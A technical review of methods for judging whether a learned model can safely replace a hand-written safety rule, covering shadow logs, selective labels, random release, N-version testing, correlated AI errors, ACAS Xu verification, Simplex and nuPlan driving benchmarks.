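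Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a more general exception, in which plain copying of a deterministic expert can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows only in proportion to T. The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly, applies the same parameters at every step, and is trained with log loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without some such assumption, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it consults the expert as it learns.

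A hand-written rule looks like a good candidate for this exception, because it applies the same logic at every step and a flexible model with the same inputs can probably represent it. But the guarantee depends on how the team trained the model and on how many runs, so the agreement rate in a shadow log can't establish it. Teams also often replace a rule to use different inputs, such as camera images instead of a radar distance, and the model may not be able to recover the rule's answer from those. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that errors can compound again when the model cannot represent the expert. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this mismatch, more than a shortage of data, is the main cause.

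### Outcomes that the existing decision hides

Even if no case affects the next, the existing decision can hide the outcome that a team needs to judge the model. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Medicine has a related, older concept called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper. It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to the patients they select.

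An action can also change an outcome instead of hiding it. If staff treat a patient because the old alarm sounded, and the patient stays well, the alarm looks false in the record. A shadow model that stayed silent looks right, though the patient may have stayed well only because of the treatment.

A shadow log can show what a stricter model would gain, but not what a more lenient one would risk. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a microlender whose loan officers decided every application. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, repayment records showed which of them was right. There were no such records for loans that the model would have approved but an officer refused, because those loans were never made.

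In the million-case example, calculating the second model's net gain of 40 dangerous cases required labels for the 100 cases that only the rule flagged, 20 of which were dangerous. If those cases are blocked payments, nobody can label them, and the number of dangerous ones could be anything from 0 to 100. The 60 dangerous cases that only the model flagged can still be counted, because the rule let those payments through. The model may therefore catch anywhere from 40 fewer dangerous cases than the rule to 60 more. D'Amour shows more generally that, without further assumptions, the uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the live system refused and the model would accept.

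### Why a deterministic rule is the hardest case

A longer shadow run does not reduce this uncertainty. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are recorded for a quarter of the population, and half of those are good and half bad. An optimistic model predicts a good outcome for everyone and a pessimistic model predicts a bad one, so they are equally accurate on the recorded cases. If every unrecorded outcome is good, the optimistic model is wrong about 12.5% of the whole population and the pessimistic model about 87.5%. If every unrecorded outcome is bad, the figures swap. The records are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which model is better.

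A team needs further assumptions to get a single estimate instead of a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two that are sufficient. The first is that hidden outcomes resemble visible ones among cases with the same recorded features. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of being decided either way. Human decision-makers tend to violate the first assumption. A judge, for example, sees things in the courtroom that never enter the record. A deterministic rule has no such private information, but it violates overlap completely because it blocks every payment that meets its condition, so the log contains no payment of that kind that went through.

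Standard statistical corrections then fail, and can do so without warning. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that rank items for users. In its toy example, the existing system always shows the same ranking, and a new system would show that ranking only 10% of the time. The usual estimator counts the other 90% as zero. When the outcome is sales or viewing time, this makes the new system look worse than it is. In a fraud filter that counts losses, the same error would make a lenient model look safe, because every payment it newly passes would count as free of fraud. Leaving such cases out is no better. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that trimming usually changes the population under study, and here it would remove exactly the cases that the model would newly let through.

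### Letting a random share through

A team can create overlap by letting through a small random share of the cases a rule would block, then weighting the results to represent all of those cases. Suppose a rule marks 100,000 payments for blocking, the team lets each one through with a probability of 1%, and 300 of the 1,000 released payments prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 100 marked payments, so about 30,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and 70,000 are good. This method is called inverse-probability weighting because each weight is one divided by the probability of release.

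The same sample can be used to evaluate the new model. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the general formula: multiply each recorded outcome by the probability that the new system would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old one took it. A released payment gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 if the model would pass it and 0 if the model would block it. If the model would pass 200 of the 1,000 released payments, and 10 of those are fraudulent, switching to the model would let through about 20,000 more payments, of which about 1,000 would be fraudulent.

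These estimates are unbiased but noisy. If there are M frauds and each payment has a probability p of release, the variance of the estimated total is M(1 − p)/p. With 30,000 frauds:

| Share released | Payments let through | Frauds let through | 95% margin on the estimate of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | ±10,700 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | ±3,400 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,000 | ±1,000 |

Tripling the precision requires about ten times as many frauds. Multiplying the observed 30% by the known total of 100,000 narrows the margin at 1% to about ±2,800 without requiring any more frauds. The estimate for the new model is less certain because it is based on ten frauds. Its 95% range is about 400 to 1,600.

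Equal probabilities are seldom the best choice when the team already knows which model it wants to test. It could instead release 5% of the 20,000 payments that the model would pass and none of the other 80,000. This still releases 1,000 payments, but only about 50 are frauds instead of 300, and the margin of error on the estimate of 1,000 frauds shrinks from about ±620 to ±270. However, the team could not use this sample to evaluate a later model that would pass some of the 80,000. Douglas and colleagues show that uniform randomisation gives the best protection against the worst case when the designers don't know which system they will evaluate or how likely each outcome is.

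Weighting also assumes that the outcome of one payment does not depend on what happens to the others. A fraudster with a 1% chance of success may give up, but may return with a thousand cards once the model reliably lets that kind of payment through. Random release also does not solve the problem of compounding errors, because the probabilities multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a controller departs from its rule at random on 1% of steps, a run with three particular departures in a row has a weight of one million, and no realistic log contains enough of these runs.

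### Where random release is ruled out

The 1% release let 300 frauds through, which a payments company can budget for and refund. If the 100,000 cases were emergency stops, 30% of them necessary, suppressing 1% at random would cause about 300 collisions. Even a smaller share would be unacceptable, because a single suppressed stop may kill someone. For such decisions, the team cannot identify the value of doing the opposite of the rule without other evidence or stronger assumptions.

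Some outcomes are hidden only because nobody has collected them, for example when a hospital's patient gets later care elsewhere. Mansouri tested which of these are worth tracing by masking known loan repayment outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the masked outcomes, chosen by how much each could change the answer, removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same share was chosen at random. Where the outcome never happened, experts can estimate what it would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It keeps these cases separate from those with a known outcome because the experts may be wrong.

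Differences between decision-makers also provide evidence. Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are on record, and estimates how a model would have performed if it had detained some of them. When a single deterministic rule makes every decision, there is no more lenient decision-maker to use, but an earlier version of the rule with a looser threshold might serve if the cases have not changed much since.

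Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised the advice instead of releasing defendants at random. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in a random subset of bail hearings and made the decision in all of them. In the 943 hearings where the judge didn't see it, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 195 and more lenient in 89. Only those 89 (9.4%) lack the outcome needed to compare the two. The resulting bounds were narrow enough to show that the tool alone would misclassify more defendants than the judge, for both failure to appear in court and new violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

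## Experiments that run two implementations side by side

Deciding which of two systems is right requires a source of correct answers, which software testers call an oracle. An oracle is often harder to obtain than the tests, because a computer can generate a million inputs overnight but nobody can work out a million correct outputs by hand. In the 1970s, engineers began to use additional programs in place of an oracle. Several teams write the same program from the same requirements without talking to each other, and comparing the outputs exposes any mistake that only one team made.

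Some safety systems compare the outputs of two programs in service. Knight and Leveson mention two such systems from the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay and backup procedures took over. On railways around Gothenburg, any difference between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system had to work out which program was right, because each had a safe state to fall back on.

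Other engineers proposed using the comparison for testing, by running two programs on a very large number of inputs and treating the output as correct wherever the programs agreed. A team makes the same inference when it takes a high agreement rate in a shadow log as proof of safety. The inference is sound only if the two systems rarely make the same mistake.

### From a difference to a fault

Differential testing uses the comparison only to find faults. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation applied it to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared what the compiled programs printed.

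Random text makes a poor test because a compiler rejects it at once. The team therefore built its inputs at seven levels, from strings of characters up to complete programs that ran and printed their variables. Even the low-level inputs exposed some faults. For example, one compiler could not read a number with too many leading zeros. Differences in the output of running programs first appeared at the fourth level, where every variable was declared and had a consistent type.

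A program that exposed a difference typically had 500 to 600 lines of meaningless code. An automatic reducer made a change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and ran the test again. It kept the change if the difference remained and undid it otherwise. It cycled through 23 kinds of change until a full cycle left the program unchanged. This could take 10,000 compilations, but it usually left only a few lines for a person to read.

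The team then had to decide which compiler was at fault. Crashes were easy to judge because a crash is never the right answer. Other differences could be harmless, because the C standard leaves some operations undefined and two compilers can then give different results without either being wrong. To catch these cases, the team regenerated the program with a check around every arithmetic operation and discarded the test if a check failed. People examined the remaining differences. Most of the faults were in the compilers Digital was using for comparison rather than in its own.

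McKeeman also considers replacing an old compiler with a new one. In that case, differential testing flags every result that differs from the old compiler's, correct or not, because existing customers depend on the old behaviour.

A team can reduce a logged disagreement between a rule and a model in much the same way, by rerunning both offline on copies of the case and setting one field after another to a typical value. If they still disagree when only the amount and the country are unusual, the reviewer has two fields to examine instead of two hundred. The method is less reliable for learned models, which may give odd results for combinations of values that never occur in practice. Digital's developers objected to random tests on similar grounds, and "Nobody would do that" was a typical reply to a bug report.

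The number of differences is also a poor measure of the number of faults. A random tester finds the same bug repeatedly until somebody fixes it, and a shadow log likewise records the same disagreement many times.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million further inputs and compared the 241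 yes-or-no results it gave for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

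Some pairs were far worse than this average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of them. Independence would predict less than one shared failure for that pair. A tester who used version 20 to check version 8 would have had no correct answer to compare with on any input where version 8 was wrong. (The two could still have differed in some of the 241 results, since Knight and Leveson counted any error as a failure.)

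About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounding. The researchers found no ambiguity in the specification that explained these mistakes and suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

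Supporters of multi-version programming objected strongly. Their leading figure, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, argued that the students had followed a casual process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. A UCLA study with six versions found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same input, and different faults can make them do so. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs that reached the same conclusion as theirs, and whose team included one of their critics.

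The reply is convincing on independence, but it leaves open whether a better process would reduce shared failures, which neither side had tested in a controlled comparison. Using multiple versions still greatly reduced failures in the experiment. According to a table in the reply, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one.

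### Shared mistakes among AI models

AI has made additional versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Failures among the other 21 again coincided, on 429 inputs rather than the expected 115. The main cause was a geometric mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them.

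Taking the majority vote of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad version, which produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Voting could not remove the shared mistake. Among the 21 versions that failed, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

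*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming tasks. In an average task, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. The share rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Five-way voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a little. Combining different models helped more, but the failures were still far from independent.

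Questions with fixed answers give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that this rate was 87% for legal questions. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

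The studies disagree about whether better models fail in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. They may disagree because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers were the same, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed on the same tests. Most of the models in both studies are well behind the current ones.

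When a safety decision has only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same, so the second measure matters more. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) estimates how often two AI readers that give true-or-false verdicts are wrong together. A second reader exposed only a third to two-fifths of the better reader's mistakes, and choosing one from a different model family barely helped.

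How much of this overlap is excessive depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without any deeper connection, so a baseline that ignores difficulty exaggerates their dependence. This matters for explaining the overlap, but a team that relies on disagreements to find misses won't find the shared ones, whatever their cause.

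The same problem affects teams that use another model to label disagreements between the two implementations. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. They found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. They recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model on cases with known answers.

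### When one side is learned

The compiler engineers could consult the C standard, and Knight and Leveson had a reference program. A team that replaces a safety rule with a learned model often has neither, unless it only wants an exact copy of the rule.

Learned models also produce many differences that don't affect safety. Suppose a rule brakes when the time to a collision falls below 2 seconds, and a model estimates that time from camera images with a typical error of 0.05 seconds. When the true time is 1.98 seconds, the rule brakes but the model may not. A moment later, both do. If the systems decide twenty times a second, nearly every braking event could add such a disagreement to the log.

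Teams usually allow a tolerance. The A310 system, for example, used a threshold and a delay. In the braking example, a team could ignore differences that last less than 0.2 seconds. But a model that always brakes 0.15 seconds late would then pass every comparison, and at 20 metres per second the vehicle would travel 3 metres further before braking. The team needs to look at the average difference as well as the number of cases outside the tolerance. It should also set the tolerance according to the harm a delay could do, before seeing how many disagreements each setting would remove.

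Tolerances cause trouble even in hand-written software. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because rounding had produced spurious failures in an earlier experiment. The AI-written programs used such a function too, but it still caused disagreements. Some programs measured the angle on the opposite side from the reference program. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but the permitted error scales with the size of the angle, so borderline cases came out differently. Ron and colleagues attribute these disagreements to an ambiguity in the specification.

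Repairs also differ. A compiler engineer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code and change them, but a learned model has no such lines. Retraining it to fix one case can cause negative flips, which are cases that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong, so the team has to repeat the comparison on cases that had already passed.

### Replacing collision-avoidance tables with networks

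A learned replacement is easiest to check when the old system has a defined answer for every input. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, comes close to this. Its logic is a lookup table that engineers computed by optimisation, and it is as deterministic as a hand-written rule. The table gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The table takes up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware.

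In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. A tiny error in a score can change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal, so they used a training penalty that helped preserve the order of the advisories. In their simulated encounters, the network performed better than the table, so their disagreements were not all harmful.

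A network that performs better on average can still give a dangerous answer for some inputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, and each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once each neuron is assigned one of these two behaviors, the network becomes a set of linear equations. Trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations would be impossible, so Reluplex considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to.

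An engineer gives the program a region of inputs and a property that should hold throughout it. One property was that the network must not prefer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program then searches for an input that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including untested ones. The researchers proved most of their ten properties for the networks they tried, but found counterexamples to two. One property failed in 35 networks and the other in a single network, which changed a weak left turn to an advisory it should not have given.

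Such a search can find faults but cannot repair them. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) describes one remedy, a hand-written override rule that replaces the network's action when its input and output meet specified conditions. DeepRM, a neural network that assigns computing jobs, sometimes allocated resources to a job that did not exist, so its developers used a rule that makes the system do nothing in that case. Katz warns that override rules can accumulate and conflict as developers discover more faults. Many hand-written rule sets became hard to maintain in the same way.

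Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) checked the networks against the table itself rather than against a few selected properties. They divided the inputs into small boxes and tried to verify that the network agrees with the table throughout each one. Their hybrid system uses the network in the boxes where verification succeeds and keeps the corresponding parts of the table for the others. A check at run time determines which box the current encounter is in. The system saves less memory than a network alone, but no encounter depends on an unverified part of the network.

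The table has entries only at grid points, and an aircraft is nearly always between them, so agreement between the network and the table needs a careful definition. One reasonable definition requires the network to choose an advisory that the table gives at one of the surrounding grid points. Near a boundary between two advisories, this definition permits either.

### Proof over a region and agreement on a sample

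A proof can rule out faults that a large sample would probably miss. Suppose a system with five inputs gives the wrong answer in a region that covers one-twentieth of each input's range. That region makes up about three ten-millionths of all combinations (0.05⁵), so a test of a million random inputs would miss it about 73% of the time. In live use, however, the fault could appear every day if inputs from that region are common.

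Samples are especially weak when the required failure rate is very low. US aviation authorities accept no more than about one failure in a billion hours for the most critical systems, as Knight and Leveson explain. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that running several versions does not avoid the problem. The calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and experiments cannot establish this at such low failure rates either.

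A proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, and rounding on the aircraft's computer can make the network behave differently from that description. The proof does not cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance. If the proven property is agreement with the table, the network also repeats any bad advice in the table. Live comparison can expose sensor faults and unexpected inputs, so a team that can prove agreement still has reason to run the new system in shadow.

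The method also needs a small number of well-defined inputs and a baseline that gives an output for every input in the region being checked. Katz noted in 2020 that formal checks of neural networks did not scale well. A camera image has millions of values, and for most decisions about images, nobody can define the relevant region of inputs, such as all images that contain a pedestrian.

### Letting a simple controller take over

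The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, allows the two implementations to disagree. A complex controller with better performance normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop if the simple controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres before the switch, so the simple controller must take over while at least 27 metres remain. While more than 27 metres remain, the complex controller may do things the simple one never would, and the car can still stop safely.

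The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Engineers must have verified the simple controller. A rule baseline does not qualify merely because it has been in service for years.
- They must know from which states it can recover. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 27 would switch much too late.
- The monitor must see the true state. If it shares a faulty distance sensor with the complex controller, neither will notice the obstacle.
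- The switch must work in time, whatever the complex controller is doing.

Simplex therefore suits machines with a clear physical safe state, and some production vehicles with two driving stacks apply a related idea. It is harder to apply to a medical alarm, where neither sounding nor staying silent is always safe. A team that already has a shadow log would use Simplex to check whether the simple controller could still recover after each disagreement, instead of counting how often the two controllers disagree. If the log was recorded with the old controller in charge, the team can check this only for situations that controller reached.

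### Planted faults in a sandbox and in shadow

Unlike the experiments above, the April 2026 experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* compares a shadow run with the tests that normally come before it. It used software upgrades for a simulated robot arm with three skills: grasping an object, aligning it and putting it down. For each skill, the researchers prepared six harmless upgrades and eight with planted faults. The faulty ones changed the interface, requested wider permissions, behaved worse or made it harder to recover from a failure.

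The upgrades first went through checks of their declared interface, permissions, behaviour and recovery. The checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 harmless ones. The pipeline also included a sandbox, where upgrades ran in isolation with added noise and delays, and a shadow stage. The shadow version ran in a parallel simulator because an arm cannot follow two controllers at once.

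In an average run, the sandbox found 24 cases of policy drift (behaviour moving towards the limits of what the safety policy allowed), 18 stalls and 6 cases of weakened recovery. Shadow deployment found 17 more cases of policy drift and all 8 cases of unstable retries. These counts give a 66 to 34 split between sandbox and shadow detections. The overall split was 60 to 40, presumably because shadow deployment also found further stalls.

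The 40% is a share of the regressions detected, so it leaves out any that both stages missed. The split also depends on the order of the stages. The sandbox came first, so shadow deployment received credit only for what the sandbox had missed, though it might have found many of the same problems if it had run first. The "live" inputs also came from a simulator that the researchers had built.

The researchers also used recorded data, rather than a full rerun of the experiment, to estimate what would happen without the shadow stage. Unsafe activations rise from 0% to 6.2%, while the arm's success rate hardly changes, which suggests that a team watching only task success would not notice the increase. They reran this variant on a smaller scale and report differences of less than two percentage points.

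The full pipeline could also return to the previous version if an upgrade went wrong after activation. When the researchers disturbed the sensors, the timing or the positions of objects, about 80% of attempts to switch back restored safe operation. The other 20% failed even in a simulator, where the old version was always available. A team that plans to rely on switching back therefore needs to test the switch as well as the new model.

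## Simulation experiments: matching recorded driving against driving well

A driving simulator can test a planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and the test measures how far that path is from the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, and the resulting drive is scored for collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Researchers can run both tests on the same scenarios to see how well open-loop results predict closed-loop results, a comparison that shadow deployment cannot provide because the shadow model never controls the car.

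The open-loop score measures agreement with a human driver rather than with a rule, but it is still relevant to shadow comparisons with a rule baseline because those are also open-loop tests. The size of the effect may differ, since human driving contains more examples of recovery than driving by a precise rule.

### The 2023 comparison on nuPlan

Most of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a simulator with about 1,300 hours of recorded driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, and the planner replans ten times a second. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. IDM can also be the planner under test. The car then follows the centre of its lane, and the formula controls its speed.

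Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the details of an influential comparison on 1,118 of these scenarios. They built three planners of their own:

- PDM-Closed is rule-based. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining three positions in the lane with five target speeds, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one with the best score.
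- PDM-Open is a small neural network trained to predict the human's path. Its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other road users.
- PDM-Hybrid takes the path from PDM-Closed and uses a learned model to correct its later part.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score (IDM traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule | 38 | 77 |
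| PDM-Closed | Rule | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule with learned correction | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open, a learned planner, has the highest open-loop score in the table, even though it had no way to detect a car in its path. Its closed-loop score is the lowest in the table.

PDM-Hybrid's learned correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the closed-loop score at 92. The correction improved the later part of each plan, which has almost no effect on the driving because the car replans before reaching it. A team that measured only agreement with the recorded driving would have reported a large improvement, even though the planner drove no better than before.

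*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for nuPlan's own baselines. IDM scored 30 in open loop and 76 in closed loop, while UrbanDriver, a learned planner, scored 90 and 67.

### Why the two scores differ

Rule-based planners lose open-loop points for driving differently from the human, even if they drive well. Suppose a planner has a target speed of 40 kilometres per hour on a stretch where the human drove at 50. After five seconds, its planned position is at least 10 metres behind the human's, and nuPlan counts a gap of more than 8 metres at that point as a miss. If more than 30% of the plans in a scenario are misses, the whole scenario scores zero. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the structural reasons why the two kinds of score disagree.

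Learned planners have the opposite problem, because open loop hides the consequences of their small errors. Suppose a planner lets the car drift to the right by 10 centimetres every second on a straight road at 10 metres per second. In open loop, the simulator puts the car back on the human's path before each new plan, so the error never exceeds 80 centimetres, even at the end of an eight-second plan. nuPlan's formula would give this planner about 97 points out of 100. In closed loop, the drift continues, and a car that starts with 75 centimetres between its side and the edge of the road leaves the road after 7.5 seconds and scores zero for the scenario. A real learned planner may do worse than this steady drift, because its errors can compound.

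PDM-Open also has no information about other vehicles, and open-loop testing hides this fault. In open loop, the network can continue braking that the human driver has begun, but in closed loop it has no input that would make it start braking for another vehicle. Its low closed-loop score therefore reflects both missing inputs and compounding errors, and the experiment does not separate the two.

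### When an open-loop score does predict driving

Later studies looked for open-loop scores that predict closed-loop driving better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners that had taken both kinds of test. Distance from the human's path was nearly useless. Of seven systems, the one closest to the human had the second-lowest closed-loop score. (They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, though the figures in their table work out at −0.14. Neither is distinguishable from zero with seven systems.)

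A different open-loop score predicted the closed-loop score much better. Instead of measuring the distance to the human's path, it checks whether each planned four-second path collides with the recorded traffic, whether it leaves the road, and whether it makes progress. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90, and it put only three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. This is encouraging, but eight systems is a small sample, and repeated closed-loop runs of the same system can differ by about five points.

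SafeDrive, one of the wrongly ordered systems, scored best on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute its low closed-loop rank to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the version of the closed-loop score used here omits those penalties. Excessive caution may still have lowered its score in other ways, such as by leaving the car stuck in traffic.

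The best evidence for open-loop scores comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study at the self-driving company Waymo that compares models of one design that differ in size and amount of training. As training computation increased, the models' paths came closer to the recorded ones, and the models failed fewer closed-loop scenarios. The researchers argue that earlier studies found no link between the two measures because they compared planners that differed in many ways at once.

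This explanation is plausible, but the closed-loop test in the Waymo study also rewards similarity to the human, because a scenario counts as failed if the model collides or makes much more or much less progress than the human did. By contrast, *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict other road users' movements and found that more accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. Models with up to 86% fewer parameters sometimes did as well or better.

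The Waymo result gives a team with a shadow log some support for using agreement to compare successive versions of one model. It gives much less support for comparing a model with a hand-written rule this way, because the two differ in design, inputs and typical errors.

### More realistic traffic

The high closed-loop scores of rule-based planners may partly reflect how the traffic is simulated. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that IDM traffic may give the IDM planner an "unfair advantage", because the planner and the traffic make similar assumptions. This cannot explain the whole 2023 result, because when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements instead, IDM scored 76, PDM-Closed 93 and PDM-Open 50.

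In late 2025, two teams replaced the IDM traffic with models learned from recorded traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing noise. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) used SMART, an existing traffic model. Both tested planners on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. The table gives each closed-loop score before and after the change of traffic.

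| Planner | Type | IDM → diffusion traffic (nuPlan-R) | IDM → SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's drive | Recording | 69 → 86 | 69 → 64 |
| IDM | Rule | 62 → 57 | 62 → 55 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule | 75 → 67 | 76 → 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule with learned correction | 76 → 67 | 76 → 72 |
| PlanTF | Learned by imitation | 60 → 73 | 59 → 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 69 → 76 | 68 → 63 |
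| CaRL | Learned by driving in simulation | Not tested | 85 → 82 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned planners. Most of the learned planners they tested scored higher, though one fell from 52 to 51. With SMART traffic, however, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner also lost points. The two teams' scores with IDM traffic are within two points, so the difference in their results must come mainly from the new traffic.

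The first row, a replay of the human's drive, suggests a reason. The replay cannot react to anything, yet it gained 17 points in nuPlan-R, more than any planner. The diffusion model moves only the vehicles that interact most with the test car, while the others repeat their recorded movements. Traffic that stays close to the recording probably favours any planner that drives as the human did, and PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation. Their gains may therefore be due to similarity to the human as much as to skill in traffic.

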